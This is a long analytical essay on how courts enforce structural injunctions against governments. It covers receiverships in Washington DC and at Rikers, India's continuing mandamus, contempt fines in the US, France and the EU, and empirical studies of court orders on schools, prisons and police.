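*LaShawn A.*, a case about neglected and abused children in the District of Columbia, went through nearly every stage of court supervision. Lawyers for the children sued in 1989, and two years later the trial judge found failures in almost every area of the District's child welfare system. The parties agreed on a decree, with a research organisation as monitor. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *LaShawn A. v. Fenty* recounts that the District failed to comply and that in November 1994 the judge appointed three receivers, each responsible for one part of the system. The receivers found their powers too narrow. In May 1995 the judge held the District in contempt and put the whole system under a general receiver.

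An appeals court thought this gave the receiver too much power. In 1998 it held that the receiver could override local law only if the judge had considered the alternatives, found the step necessary and identified the federal law that justified it. The receiver never needed to override local law. The District met a set of agreed conditions, and the receivership ended in July 2001.

The monitor stayed, and services in many areas improved until 2007. In January 2008, four sisters were found dead in their home. The agency had already received reports that the family's children might be suffering abuse or neglect. Calls to its hotline rose sharply, and the agency could not cope. That October, the District agreed to include the monitor and the children's lawyers in choosing a new director. Instead, the mayor made his choice, and an official telephoned the lawyers shortly before the announcement.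 The District also had to give the court a detailed plan for 2009, but it submitted five pages covering six months. In 2010, the judge held the District and the mayor in contempt, without a fine, and refused to end the decree. Court supervision lasted until 2021.

After six years under a receiver, the agency had improved enough for the District to take it back, but the District's leaders were no more eager to follow the court's orders. A receivership may even weaken their sense of responsibility, since voters can't fairly blame a mayor for an agency that someone else is running.

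Swain tried to avoid that problem in New York. The prisoners wanted a receiver with "sweeping powers", and the city wanted her to give its own correction commissioner more authority. She rejected both, according to Law360's *Judge Taps Ex-CIA, Corrections Pro To Clean Up NYC's Rikers*. In May 2025 she announced an outside "remediation manager", who would answer only to the court but work with the commissioner. Inner City Press (2025) quotes her finding that this collaboration helped make the order the least intrusive remedy, as the Prison Litigation Reform Act requires.

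Nicholas Deml, who used to run Vermont's prisons, got the job in January 2026. He can hire, dismiss and transfer staff, change procedures in 18 areas and give the commissioner orders, according to Infobae's *Un proceso judicial de hasta siete años buscará poner fin* (2026). Within those areas, his powers look much like a receiver's. Swain suggested the work could take up to seven years, and she will return authority to the city in stages as it meets particular goals.

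Eight months after Deml's appointment, the constitutional violations persisted and some might have worsened, according to the Nunez Independent Monitor's *Status Report* (2026). Officers had abandoned their posts or skipped their rounds around the time of each of the three most recent deaths. In December the monitor still warned of an "ongoing risk of harm" (Lau, 2026, *An ‘ongoing risk of harm’ on Rikers Island persists, says federal monitor*). It is too early to judge Deml's work, but his appointment has not produced quick results.

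### Continuing mandamus in India

India's Supreme Court developed continuing mandamus in *Vineet Narain v. Union of India*. In 1991 investigators looking into the funding of Kashmiri militants found diaries that appeared to record payments to leading politicians and officials. The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), the national detective agency, did little about them. Vineet Narain, a journalist, petitioned the Supreme Court in 1993.

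With an ordinary mandamus, the judges would have ordered the CBI to investigate and closed the case. But the CBI answered to the government, and some of the people in the diaries were powerful, so it might well have gone back to doing nothing. The judges therefore kept the case open and made the CBI report on its progress, sometimes in closed hearings. They also told it not to give details to anyone the investigation might affect. Once the CBI had charged a suspect, the ordinary criminal courts took over.

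The Supreme Court's supervision led the CBI to charge several prominent politicians, but the leading prosecutions collapsed because the diaries were not enough to prove bribery. In its final judgment, in December 1997, the court tried to protect the CBI from future political pressure. Its directions included a minimum two-year term for the director and oversight by an independent commission.

The Right to Food case used the same method on a much larger scale. In April 2001 the People's Union for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, told the Supreme Court that people were starving in Rajasthan while the government held tens of millions of tonnes of grain. The court issued interim orders, which take effect before a final judgment. On 28 November 2001 it made the benefits of eight existing food programmes legal entitlements.

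The best-known part of that order required every government or government-aided primary school to give each child a cooked midday meal with at least 300 calories and 8 to 12 grams of protein, on at least 200 days a year. Many states had been handing out dry grain instead. They had three months to start serving cooked meals in half of their districts, beginning with the poorest, and three more to reach the rest.

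Many states missed those deadlines. In May 2002 the court appointed two commissioners, N.C. Saxena and S.R. Sankaran, both former senior civil servants, to monitor compliance nationwide. They could look into complaints, question state governments and use local organisations to find out what was happening in villages. They could not punish anyone, so they reported to the court, which issued new orders and deadlines. The case stayed open until 2017, four years after Parliament had written school meals and other food entitlements into law.

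Continuing mandamus lets judges correct an order as they learn more, which would have helped in Los Angeles. But it takes much of their time and depends heavily on their persistence.

### When the defendant holds the information

All of these tools depend on people inside the institution, who know more than the court and may not want to share what they know. On 1 September 2026, the chief of staff to New York's correction commissioner sent managers instructions not to share any "idea, strategy, or work" with Deml, Martin or City Hall before briefing the commissioner. Staff also had to send a deputy commissioner minutes of every conversation with the court's teams. *NYC jail reform seemed on track* (Kost, 2026) reports that Martin learned of this only through an anonymous tip.

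The department suspended the rule about minutes a day later. Swain then reminded it that the monitoring team had a right to "unencumbered, direct access" to every employee, including confidential conversations without a supervisor present. Martin pointed out that if staff had been following the instructions, nobody could have told him about them in confidence. Margo Schlanger, a law professor who has been a court monitor, told Kost that a monitor who hears everything through the commissioner gets "a tilted, packaged, edited view".

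Confidential interviews are therefore among the most useful things an order can provide, as are unannounced visits. Gee's monitors in the *Flores* case can make unannounced visits and inspect ICE's records. Courts still have to enforce these rights. *Calif. Judge Holds Off On Sanctioning ICE Amid GEO Talks* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that in September 2026 another federal judge in California put off sanctioning ICE after the agency said it was working to give monitors access to detainees' health records.

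An order can also make the court less dependent on the defendant by using outside information, as the French judges did with emissions figures and the Indian commissioners did with local organisations. In orders against companies, technical committees and outside auditors can provide this information. If the numbers have to come from the defendant, the order should require the underlying records instead of an average. A list of every child in custody, with arrival dates, would have exposed the gap in ICE's figures immediately.

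Access is of little use when the institution doesn't have the information. The Nunez Independent Monitor found in September 2026 that New York's correction department could not reliably say where all its staff were assigned. More than ten years into the decree, Deml's team and a consultant had only nearly finished working out how the department deployed its officers. A court has to order such a defendant to keep proper records before the court can check much else.

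## What courts can do when a deadline is missed

When a deadline is missed, courts usually ask for an explanation and give more detailed instructions before they make anyone pay, and they seldom jail anyone. California exceeded court-ordered limits on vacant mental health posts in its prisons for about 20 years before a judge set fines.

### Orders to explain, and more detailed orders

In American courts, a judge who suspects disobedience can issue an order to show cause, which requires the defendant to explain why the judge should not hold it in contempt. The judge may not be able to tell whether an agency lacks staff or is stalling. Parrillo, a Yale law professor, examined court dockets in which US agencies had trouble complying (2019). He concluded that the central problem for judges was finding out why the agency was falling short and whether it could do more.

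In April 2025, for example, Judge Paula Xinis ordered the US government to report daily on what it was doing to bring back Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had deported to El Salvador despite a ruling that forbade it. The reports contained little information, so she let his lawyers question officials under oath. The government brought him back in June, but did so to prosecute him.

A judge can also order a senior official to explain a missed deadline in person. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, summoned the acting head of ICE because a detainee had not received a hearing that Schiltz had ordered. ICE released the man and Schiltz cancelled the summons, but he also published a list of 96 orders that, by his count, ICE had violated in 74 cases.

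If the explanation is poor, the judge can write a more detailed order. Arkansas prison officials kept men in crowded, filthy isolation cells for years after a court told them to improve conditions. In 1976 the judge limited each stay to 30 days. The Supreme Court upheld that limit two years later in *Hutto v. Finney*, partly because the earlier orders had failed. Disobedience can therefore justify an order that would have been too intrusive at the start. A detailed order also makes contempt easier to prove, because the defendant can no longer claim it didn't know what to do.

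### Civil contempt

Civil contempt is a finding that a party disobeyed a court order, with sanctions meant to force compliance or compensate the people harmed. In a US federal court, the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant broke a specific order, but doesn't have to prove intent. The usual sanction is a fine that the defendant can avoid or stop by complying, which lawyers call purging the contempt.

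CFMG, which provided health care at the Monterey County Jail in California, failed to meet 43 requirements of a settlement and the plan for carrying it out. In 2023 a judge held it in contempt and gave it six months to comply. After that it would owe $25,000 for each requirement still unmet, and again at every later round of monitoring. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Settlement of CFMG’s Civil Contempt Liability* (2026) reports that the monitors still found violations in almost every category of care after the six months.

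CFMG's contract ended in December 2025. It settled the fines for $2.47 million, which will go to the prisoners harmed by its disobedience, according to RBGG (2026), a law firm that represented them. The threat of fines had not led CFMG to provide adequate care.

### When a fine needs a jury

A judge can impose civil contempt fines without a jury. A criminal sanction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt and, if it is serious, a jury trial. Whether a fine is civil or criminal depends on what it does, not on what the judge calls it.

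The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Int'l Union, United Mine Workers of America v. Bagwell* (1994). During a coal strike, a Virginia judge ordered the miners' union to stop unlawful conduct such as violence and blocking mine entrances. He found 72 violations, fined the union $642,000, and said he would fine it $100,000 for each future violent violation and $20,000 for any other. He later found more than 400 further violations. The fines came to over $64 million, and he ordered the union to pay about $12 million of that to the companies and $52 million to the state and two counties.

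The union and the companies settled the strike and asked the judge to cancel the fines. He refused to cancel the $52 million owed to the state and the counties. The Supreme Court held that these fines, which did not compensate anyone for a loss, were criminal, so the union should have had a jury. The union's ability to avoid the fines by obeying did not make them civil, because any criminal penalty can be avoided that way. The judge had in effect written a code of conduct for a whole union, decided for himself when its members had broken it, and set the punishment.

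The Supreme Court contrasted this with a daily fine for failing to do what a court has ordered, which stops when the person complies. Most missed deadlines are closer to the daily-fine case, because the defendant has left a task undone. *Bagwell* still complicates enforcement of a large structural injunction with hundreds of provisions, because the Court also thought that disputes over out-of-court disobedience of complex orders often need especially careful fact-finding. A judge who wants to avoid a jury trial can announce the fine in advance, attach it to one measurable task and use the money to help the claimants.

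### Making officials pay

Taxpayers pay for a fine on a city, so a judge may be tempted to fine the officials who are refusing to comply. A judge did this in Yonkers, New York, after a court found that the city had deliberately segregated its housing. The city agreed to a consent decree that required new housing legislation, but in August 1988 the council refused to pass the legislation.

Judge Leonard Sand fined the city of Yonkers $100 for the first day and doubled the fine each day. He also fined four councilmen who had voted no $500 a day each. An appeals court stopped the personal fines after seven days, while the city's kept growing. The city closed libraries and parks, cut rubbish collection and laid off 447 employees, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The council gave in when the city's fines reached $820,000, about the total that daily doubling from $100 produces in 13 days.

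In *Spallone v. United States* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that Sand had abused his discretion by fining the councilmen when he did. Chief Justice William Rehnquist thought that personal fines would make legislators vote to protect their own money rather than for the good of the city. He wrote that a judge should consider sanctions on individual members only if fining the city has failed "to produce compliance within a reasonable time" (quoted in Education Week, 1990). Justice William Brennan, writing for the dissenters, would have trusted Sand's judgement that fining the city might not be enough.

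The outcome in Yonkers supports Rehnquist's position, because the council gave in after the personal fines had stopped. But residents, who had no vote on the council, lost their libraries in the meantime. The ruling also allows personal sanctions as a later step, and its reasoning about votes applies less obviously to an official who runs an agency. South Africa's Constitutional Court was dealing with such an official when it made the minister Bathabile Dlamini pay part of the costs in the social grants case.

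### Criminal contempt

Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience with a fixed fine or a jail term that later compliance doesn't cancel. A federal judge normally has to ask the Justice Department to prosecute and can appoint a private lawyer if the department declines. Companies can also face criminal contempt, and in 2025 a judge referred Apple to prosecutors.

The president can block criminal contempt sanctions against federal officials by pardoning them, as The New Republic's *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven’t Used Yet* points out. Local officials can be pardoned too. In July 2017 a judge convicted Joe Arpaio, a former Arizona sheriff, of criminal contempt for defying an order to stop detaining people solely on suspicion that they were in the country illegally. President Donald Trump pardoned him the following month, before he was sentenced.

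### Contempt against US federal agencies

*The Endgame of Administrative Law* (Parrillo, 2018) was the first general study of how federal courts respond when the federal government disobeys them. It was based on a search of thousands of opinions, mostly from trial courts, and on court filings, archives and interviews. *Achieving Agency Compliance* (2017), The Regulatory Review's pre-publication summary of the findings, reports more than 80 opinions in which a court had held an agency or its officials in contempt. Judges tried to fine an agency in only 12 cases, and appeals courts "consistently blocked the fines".

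The law on contempt fines against federal agencies is unsettled. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, and the general law allowing suits against agencies doesn't cover money damages. Judges and scholars disagree about whether a contempt fine counts as damages, and the higher courts have avoided settling the question. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes Parrillo's view that these courts have deliberately kept it uncertain while blocking all but a few minor sanctions. An agency therefore can't be completely sure it won't be fined.

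In *Land v. Dollar*, an early 1950s dispute that Parrillo uses as an example, a shipping family claimed that the government was unlawfully keeping its company's shares. An appeals court held senior officials in contempt for not returning them, but the Supreme Court delayed the sanctions until the two sides settled. The Cato Institute quotes Justice Robert Jackson's objection that the "evil influence of such an example will be increased by delay".

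Parrillo nevertheless argues that a contempt finding has considerable power even without a sanction, because it shames the officials involved. Agency heads and government lawyers belong to professions that treat disobeying a court as disgraceful, and they work hard to avoid such a finding. His evidence that sanctions rarely survive is strong, but his claim about shame is harder to test because nobody can count the disobedience that the threat of contempt prevented. The claim also assumes that officials care what judges and other lawyers think of them.

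Events since 2025 have cast doubt on that assumption. On 15 March 2025 Judge James Boasberg ordered the government not to hand over Venezuelan men whom it was flying to El Salvador. The government handed them over anyway, and in April he found probable cause to believe that officials had committed criminal contempt. An appeals panel threw out his finding in August by two votes to one. In November the full appeals court left him free to continue, but in December a panel halted the testimony he had scheduled. As in the pattern Parrillo described, a trial judge pursued sanctions and appeals judges stopped him.

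In February 2026 Judge Laura Provinzino, in Minnesota, held government lawyer Matthew Isihara in civil contempt and fined him $500 a day until ICE returned a former detainee's identity papers. Daniel Rosen, the chief federal prosecutor there, called this "a lawless abuse of judicial power", according to The New Republic. Still, pressure from judges helped bring Abrego Garcia back and free the detainee in Schiltz's case. Orders about one named person are easy to check and obey, and officials may comply with those while resisting orders that affect a whole policy.

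### France: €40 million for air pollution

Courts have had more success collecting money from governments outside the US federal system. France uses a periodic penalty called an *astreinte*. The court sets the rate in advance and later decides how much the defendant owes. It can reduce or cancel the sum even if the defendant has disobeyed.

The Conseil d'État's *Association Les Amis de la Terre France et autres* (2025) describes the largest French example. In July 2017 the court ordered the government to produce and carry out plans to bring nitrogen dioxide and fine particles below the legal limits in the shortest possible time, and to send the plans to the European Commission by 31 March 2018. The plans were insufficient, and in July 2020 the court gave the government six more months, after which it would owe €10 million for every half-year of delay.

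The government paid €10 million for the first half of 2021 and €20 million for the following year. The court halved the rate for the year to July 2023, reducing the payment to €10 million, because six of the eight problem areas were no longer over the limit. The claimants then asked for another €20 million and a doubled rate in future. The court refused both in April 2025 and declared that the government had carried out the 2017 order.

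Les Amis de la Terre, the environmental association that had brought the case, received only €160,000 of the €40 million. About €34.6 million went to four public agencies that work on energy, health, infrastructure and industrial risk, and the rest to local bodies that monitor air quality. French law lets a court withhold part of a penalty from the claimant to prevent a windfall, and that part normally goes to the state budget. Here the state would have been paying itself, so the court chose recipients with enough independence from the government.

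At the worst monitoring station in the Paris area, the average concentration of nitrogen dioxide fell from 73 micrograms per cubic metre in 2019 to 46 in 2023, against a limit of 40. The number of Paris stations over the limit fell from nine to three. When the court closed the case, it relied on a forecast that the last of these stations would comply in 2026.

It is unclear how much the penalty contributed to the improvement. Drivers were replacing old cars anyway, and cities, rather than the government paying the penalty, took some of the measures. For instance, the City of Paris cut the speed limit on its ring road from 70 to 50 km/h in October 2024. At one of the last stations over the pollution limit, the average pollution level over the next five months was 5.9 micrograms lower than in the same months a year earlier.

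### Washington State: $100,000 a day

Washington's constitution makes funding public schools the state's "paramount duty". In the *McCleary* case, the Washington Supreme Court held in 2012 that the legislature was failing in that duty, and it set a deadline of 1 September 2018 for full funding. In January 2014 the justices ordered a year-by-year plan by 30 April. When the state didn't produce one, the court held it in contempt but waited for the legislature's 2015 session before imposing a sanction, according to the court's *McCleary v. State*.

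That session ended without a plan, and on 13 August 2015 the justices began fining the state $100,000 a day, according to the Associated Press' *Attorney General asks state Supreme Court to end sanctions over education funding* (2016). The money was supposed to go into a separate account for schools, but more than two years later the legislature had neither opened the account nor set aside the money.

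By November 2017 the state had met all the court's requirements except full funding of school salaries, which the legislature had delayed until the 2019–20 school year, a year too late. The court kept the fine running. In 2018 legislators moved the salary funding forward by a year and paid $105.2 million into a penalty account, which covered 1,052 days of fines. They spent $84 million of that on salaries and $21.2 million on special education (later order in *McCleary v. State*, 2018). The court lifted the fine that June and refused the claimants' request for interest.

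The state changed its conduct in time for the original deadline. But the fine cost it little, because the money went to schools that it already had a duty to fund.

### California: a fine based on the savings

In 1995, prisoners with serious mental illness won *Coleman*, their case against California. The court later told the state to keep vacancies among certain mental health staff at or below 10%. In 2017 about a third of the posts for psychologists and psychiatrists were empty. Judge Kimberly Mueller gave the state one more year. It missed that deadline too, and in February 2023 she announced a schedule of monthly fines.

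The judge based the fines on what California saved by leaving the posts empty. She added up the average salaries for the posts the state would have to fill to reach the 10% limit on vacancies, then doubled the total. The fines would begin to accumulate after the end of March, and she would start contempt proceedings if the state missed the target for three months. In June 2024 she held three senior officials in contempt in their official roles and ordered payment of about $112 million.

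In *Coleman v. Newsom* (2025), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld the finding of contempt. California argued that it had substantially complied, a defence for defendants who take all reasonable steps and fall short only in technical ways. It also blamed a national staff shortage. But a defendant that claims compliance was impossible must prove it, and California's own economist declined to say that the state could not hire the psychologists. The claimants had evidence that hiring 18 more medical assistants and 63 more social workers would have met the target for those two jobs.

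The state also argued that, under *Bagwell*, such large fines were criminal. The appeals judges disagreed because California had had months to avoid the fines by hiring, and because the money would be spent on improving the prisoners' care. But they objected to the doubling. The claimants suggested it covered savings on health insurance and pensions, but Mueller had made no finding about those. The judges therefore set aside everything above the salary savings and sent the case back for her to justify the amount.

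The fines continued to accumulate, and California had deposited $155.2 million by November 2024. The two sides agreed to use the money mainly to recruit and keep staff. By the end of June 2026 the prisons had spent $62.5 million, almost four-fifths of it on retention bonuses, according to the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Coleman Fines Expenditure Tracking* (2026).

The threat of fines did not bring California into compliance, and a receiver took charge of prison mental health care in September 2025. The Office of the Receiver's *Receiver’s First Quarterly Report* (2026) still treats 90% staffing at every prison as a goal, but it records that the number of prisons with active "triage plans" for staff shortages had fallen from seven to three since September. The bonuses may have helped, but they started only two months before the receiver did, so it is hard to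 separate their effects from the receiver's.

### The European Union's penalties on its members

Under Article 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's Court of Justice can fine a country that fails to comply with one of its judgments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must first win a ruling that the country has broken EU law. If the country still doesn't comply, the Commission can return to court and ask for a lump sum, a periodic penalty or both. If a country fails to report how it has put a directive into national law, the Court can penalise it as part of the first case, but for no more than the Commission requests.

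The Commission calculates the daily penalty it proposes by multiplying a standard amount by three numbers, which reflect the seriousness of the breach, its duration and the country's ability to pay. In an ordinary second case, brought because the country has not complied with the Court's first judgment, the Court can choose a different figure.

The Court ruled against Hungary's treatment of asylum seekers in December 2020. Hungary kept most of the rules, and in June 2024 the Court ordered it to pay €200 million plus €1 million for each further day it failed to comply. Hungary refused to pay, so the Commission began deducting the money from EU funds due to the country. This avoids two problems that weaken penalties elsewhere, because the Commission can collect without Hungary's cooperation and Hungary loses the money for good. Yet by the end of 2025 the daily penalties alone exceeded €500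 million, and Viktor Orbán's government had still not complied. The procedure is also slow, with three and a half years between the two judgments.

### When delay pays

A defendant that cares only about money will compare what it gains from delay with what it expects to pay. If *G* is the gain, *F* the penalty and *p* the chance that the court will actually collect it, delay pays when

*G* > *p* × *F*

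In *McCleary*, funding the new school salaries for 2018–19 cost Washington $775.8 million for the first ten months and an expected $194 million for the last two, or $969.8 million in all. Delaying for a year would have saved the state that money, while fines of $100,000 a day would have come to $36.5 million. Even if the state was certain to pay the fines, it would have saved a net $933.3 million.

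The court would have needed to fine the state about $2.66 million a day to remove the gain, or about $5.3 million a day if the state had thought it had only a 50% chance of having to pay.

The formula also shows a weakness in the *Coleman* appeal. A fine equal to the savings removes the gain from delay only if collection is certain. If an appeals court might cancel the fine, the defendant does better on average by waiting. Mueller's doubled fine would have removed the gain even at a 50% chance of collection, but she didn't defend it on that ground, and the appeals judges didn't consider it. For US federal agencies, *p* has been close to zero, so raising the fine would achieve little.

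A fine deters less than its size suggests if the money returns to the defendant's own budget, or if taxpayers pay it while the officials responsible benefit from the delay. But the formula leaves out embarrassment, legal costs and the risk that the judge will appoint a receiver, which can matter more than the fine. Washington's legislators provided almost a billion dollars for salaries, although continuing to pay the fine would have been far cheaper.

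## What studies show about whether these orders work

A single case rarely shows whether a court order caused the change that followed. California's prison population fell after judges capped it, but voters also reduced the penalties for some offences. Researchers try to isolate the effect of orders by comparing many institutions over many years. They have done this best for American schools and prisons and less well for police departments. For social rights in other countries, they rely mostly on case studies.

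### Why simple comparisons mislead

Courts mostly supervise the worst institutions, so comparing supervised prisons with other prisons makes the orders look useless or even harmful. Comparing a prison with its own past often makes the orders look more effective than they are. People tend to sue after an unusually bad period, so conditions might have improved without an order, and prisons may be improving everywhere.

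Suppose deaths in a supervised prison system fall from 6 to 4 per 1,000 prisoners, while elsewhere they fall from 4 to 3. A before-and-after comparison credits the order with preventing two deaths per 1,000. Subtracting the change that happened elsewhere leaves one:

(4 − 6) − (3 − 4) = −1

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works even if the supervised systems were worse from the start, but not if the two groups were already changing at different rates, so researchers check whether their trends matched before the orders.

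Counting closed cases doesn't help much either. Parkin points out that an order can be useful even if it is decades old and still not fully obeyed. His examples include a 1979 order on New York City's schools.

### Schools

In *Long-run Impacts of School Desegregation & School Quality on Adult Attainments* (2011), the economist Rucker Johnson used a survey that has followed American families since 1968. His sample was 9,156 people born between 1945 and 1968, from 645 school districts that came under a desegregation order at some point. He left out districts that never had an order because he thought they were too different. He compared people by how old they were when a court first ordered their district to desegregate, since a six-year-old would spend all their school years under the order and an 18-year-old would spend none.

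Each year under an order gave Black children about a tenth of a year more education. Over 12 years that adds up to roughly one extra year, which was the size of the gap between Black and white children. Five years under an order raised Black children's wages as adults by about 15% and cut their risk of being poor in any given year by 11 percentage points. Johnson found no effect on white children.

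These findings depend on the timing of the orders being more or less accidental. Johnson argues that it was, because the NAACP sued first where it expected to win, and cases moved through the courts at different speeds. He found no sign that Black pupils' results were improving before the orders. He also ran the same analysis on failed lawsuits and found no effect. There should have been one if the real cause was whatever led families to sue.

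The main weakness is the small sample, which averages about 14 people per district, half of them Black. Some estimates also look too large. Johnson calculated that desegregation from elementary school onwards cut a Black child's chance of later going to jail or prison by 22 percentage points, yet only 8% of the Black people in his sample had ever been incarcerated. Both figures can be right only if people who missed desegregation faced a far higher risk.

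Anstreicher, Fletcher and Thompson (2022), in *The Long Run Impacts of Court-Ordered Desegregation*, built a much bigger sample, of several million people, by linking census answers to Social Security birthplace records. They concentrated on 187 fairly large, racially mixed districts. In the South, they compared Black children who were under five when an order took effect with those who were 17. As adults, the younger group scored more than 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of education and skills, and about 0.5 higher on an index of economic self-sufficiency. A gain of 0.5 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 69th percentile.

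The study found almost no effect in the rest of the country, where orders had changed the schools much less. Owen Thompson told The Hechinger Report that the big effects were "concentrated in the dismantling of de jure segregation in the South", meaning segregation required by law. The study's main limitation is that it records the county where people were born, not the school they attended, so it misclassifies some families who moved. That error would usually make the effect look smaller than it was.

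The gains may have come largely from higher school spending. Johnson found that Black children benefited more where an order raised spending per pupil by more, but he found no clear link between their gains and how much racial mixing the order produced.

Judges released more than 200 medium-sized and large school districts from desegregation orders between 1991 and 2009. *Brown Fades* (Sean Reardon and colleagues, 2012) compared them with districts still under orders and found that segregation rose gradually after release, especially in the South and in elementary schools. *Post Brown vs. the Board of Education* (Lutz, 2005) had already found a "gradual, moderate increase" in segregation. The version published in 2011 also found that Black pupils became more likely to drop out after release, but only outside the South.

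Release from desegregation orders isn't random, since a district that wants to return to neighbourhood schools has more reason to ask for it. Kelley argues in *Saving 60(b)(5)* that resegregation is a sign that the orders had been supporting integration and that judges lifted them too early. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second doesn't follow as easily, because the legal test for release concerns the effects of a district's own past discrimination, and schools can also resegregate because of where families choose or can afford to live.

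### Rosenberg and his critics

In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued that courts rarely produce significant social change alone, and he gave Congress much of the credit for desegregation. Judges can't move far from existing law or from what the other branches of government will accept, and they have no staff or money to carry out their decisions. In his view, change follows a ruling only when others supply what judges lack. For example, a government might offer money for compliance, or officials who already want reform might use the ruling as cover.

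Southern schools were his main example. Ten years after *Brown*, only about 1% of Black children there were in school with white children. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 then let the federal government withhold money from segregated schools, and in 1965 Congress greatly increased the amount they stood to lose. By the 1972–73 school year, the share had risen above 90%.

Johnson's records support Rosenberg up to a point. Districts first ordered to desegregate before 1965 took more than ten years on average to carry out a major plan, while those first ordered after 1965 took one or two. But money from Congress wasn't enough on its own either. By 1968, only 6% of the districts that would eventually desegregate under court order had carried out major plans. The figure rose to over 56% by 1972, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Green* demanded plans that worked immediately. Most districts did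 not adopt a major plan until a court ordered one or somebody threatened to sue. The orders and the money each seem to have needed the other to be effective.

Michael McCann, another political scientist, thought Rosenberg had defined success too narrowly. In *Rights at Work* (1994), he studied campaigns to raise pay in jobs done mostly by women. The campaigns won few lasting victories in court, but he concluded that suing had helped them recruit supporters and get employers to negotiate. Rosenberg objected that participants' recollections are weak evidence of cause. That objection is reasonable, but Rosenberg's method of checking whether conditions changed soon after a ruling would miss the effects McCann describes.

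### Prisons

Prison orders should fail under Rosenberg's theory, because prisoners can rarely vote and have few political allies. *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Prison Reform* (Boylan and Mocan, 2013) tested how state governments responded to these orders. It compared 12 states whose entire prison systems came under federal court orders with the other states, using data from 1951 to 2006.

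The orders were far from random, as eight of the 12 states under them were in the South. Four years before their orders, the 12 states spent about 72% as much per prisoner as other states, after adjusting for income. Two years after the orders, they spent about 102% as much. Spending hadn't dipped just before the orders, so the increase is less likely to have been a recovery from a temporary drop.

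After allowing for each state's own trend, Boylan and Mocan estimated that an order raised running costs per prisoner by 27%. They also estimated that the share of the population in prison fell by 12% and the death rate in prison fell by 20%, or about six fewer deaths a year in an average state.

The result for deaths is the least certain. It loses statistical significance when the analysis covers only Southern states or uses the court dates from an earlier study. The data also don't account for prisoners' ages, which affect how many die.

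The orders achieved much less after 1980. They still raised running costs, but by less, and they no longer had a clear effect on prison building or prisoner numbers. The estimated effect on deaths was close to zero. Boylan and Mocan point out that prisoners had lost allies by then. The NAACP had stopped bringing prison cases in 1977, legal aid was cutting back, and the Justice Department under President Reagan stopped bringing new cases. This fits Rosenberg's argument well. But part of the decline may come from how the study classifies states. It counts a state as supervised only if an order covered its whole prison system, so some of the "unsupervised" states had individual prisons under court order. Such orders were common; Kelley reports that in 2000 a quarter of state prisoners were in institutions under court orders.

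The states paid for the improvements by cutting cash welfare payments, which fell by 22% and did not recover after the orders ended. They didn't raise more revenue or cut education. Fuller had warned about this kind of side effect. The judges in the California crowding case also saw the risk, writing in 2009 that they would be reluctant to make the state spend more on prisons at the expense of others to whom it had obligations.

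These orders may also increase crime. The economist Steven Levitt (1996) found that prison crowding lawsuits slowed the growth of prison populations and that crime rose as a result. A complete assessment would have to weigh that added crime against the better conditions in prison, and none of these studies attempts that.

### Police departments

A 1994 law lets the Justice Department sue police departments that show a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights. The department usually investigates first, publishes its findings and then negotiates a consent decree with a monitor. By early 2017 it had opened 69 investigations and reached 40 agreements. Those are small numbers for a statistical study, especially because the department tends to choose cities that have just had a scandal.

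In *Police Consent Decrees and Civil Rights Litigation* (2017), Zachary Powell, Michele Meitl and John Worrall studied 23 places that came under federal supervision and estimated that civil rights lawsuits against the police fell by 23% to 36%. But lawsuits are an imperfect measure of misconduct, because publicity about a bad department can encourage victims to sue.

In *Going Local* (2020), Li Sian Goh studied killings by police, which are harder to hide. She compared departments over time and found about 29% fewer killings where a court-appointed monitor oversaw the reforms. Even large cities have few such deaths in a year, so chance can change the figures a lot. If the Justice Department stepped in after an exceptionally bad year, some of the fall would have happened anyway.

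In *Policing the Police* (2020), Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer measured the effect of investigations on crime. Most investigations were followed by less crime, including fewer murders. The exceptions were five that followed a notorious death at the hands of police, in Baltimore, Chicago, Cincinnati, Ferguson and Riverside, California. Devi and Fryer estimated that these five led to almost 900 additional murders and 34,000 additional serious crimes over two years.

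Devi and Fryer attribute the rise in crime to officers policing less actively. In Chicago, contacts between police and civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after the investigation was announced. They found no similar rise in crime in cities where a notorious death did not lead to an investigation.

Five cities is a small sample, and another change may have affected the results in Chicago. From January 2016, weeks after the investigation began, a new state law and an agreement with the American Civil Liberties Union required officers there to complete a much longer form for every street stop. Paul Cassell and Richard Fowles attributed that year's rise in murders in Chicago to the agreement. Devi and Fryer also measured the effects of announcing an investigation, not of a court order, which in Chicago came three years later. Stephen Rushin and Griffin Edwards (2017), in *De-Policing*,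 found that some crimes rose after federal intervention but that the increase faded over time. Crime might therefore rise for a year or two before a city sees the benefits of a decree.

In May 2025 the Justice Department abandoned two decrees that it had negotiated under President Biden. Louisville, where police shot and killed Breonna Taylor, had agreed to one in December 2024, and Minneapolis, where an officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, had agreed to the other in January 2025. No judge had approved either decree, so neither was a court order. The department argued that its earlier investigations had wrongly treated statistical disparities as proof of discrimination. It also closed investigations into six other police forces and withdrew its findings against them.

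Judges dismissed the Minneapolis case within a week and the Louisville case at the end of the year. Minneapolis was still bound by a separate agreement with the state's human rights department, which a state court had approved in 2023. Louisville's mayor promised a local reform plan with an independent monitor, but no court enforces it. Decrees that judges had already signed stayed in force until a judge ended them, as one did in Seattle in September 2025 after 13 years.

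### Social rights and Colombia's displaced people

Outside the United States, the evidence consists mainly of detailed case histories. *Social Rights Judgments and the Politics of Compliance* (2017), edited by Malcolm Langford, César Rodríguez-Garavito and Julieta Rossi, collects studies from 14 national and international legal systems. Compliance ranged from nearly complete to almost none. The editors attribute much of the difference to what the defendant stood to gain or lose politically, and to how the court designed and followed up its order. However, the contributors mostly studied well-known judgments, and nobody knows how typical those are.

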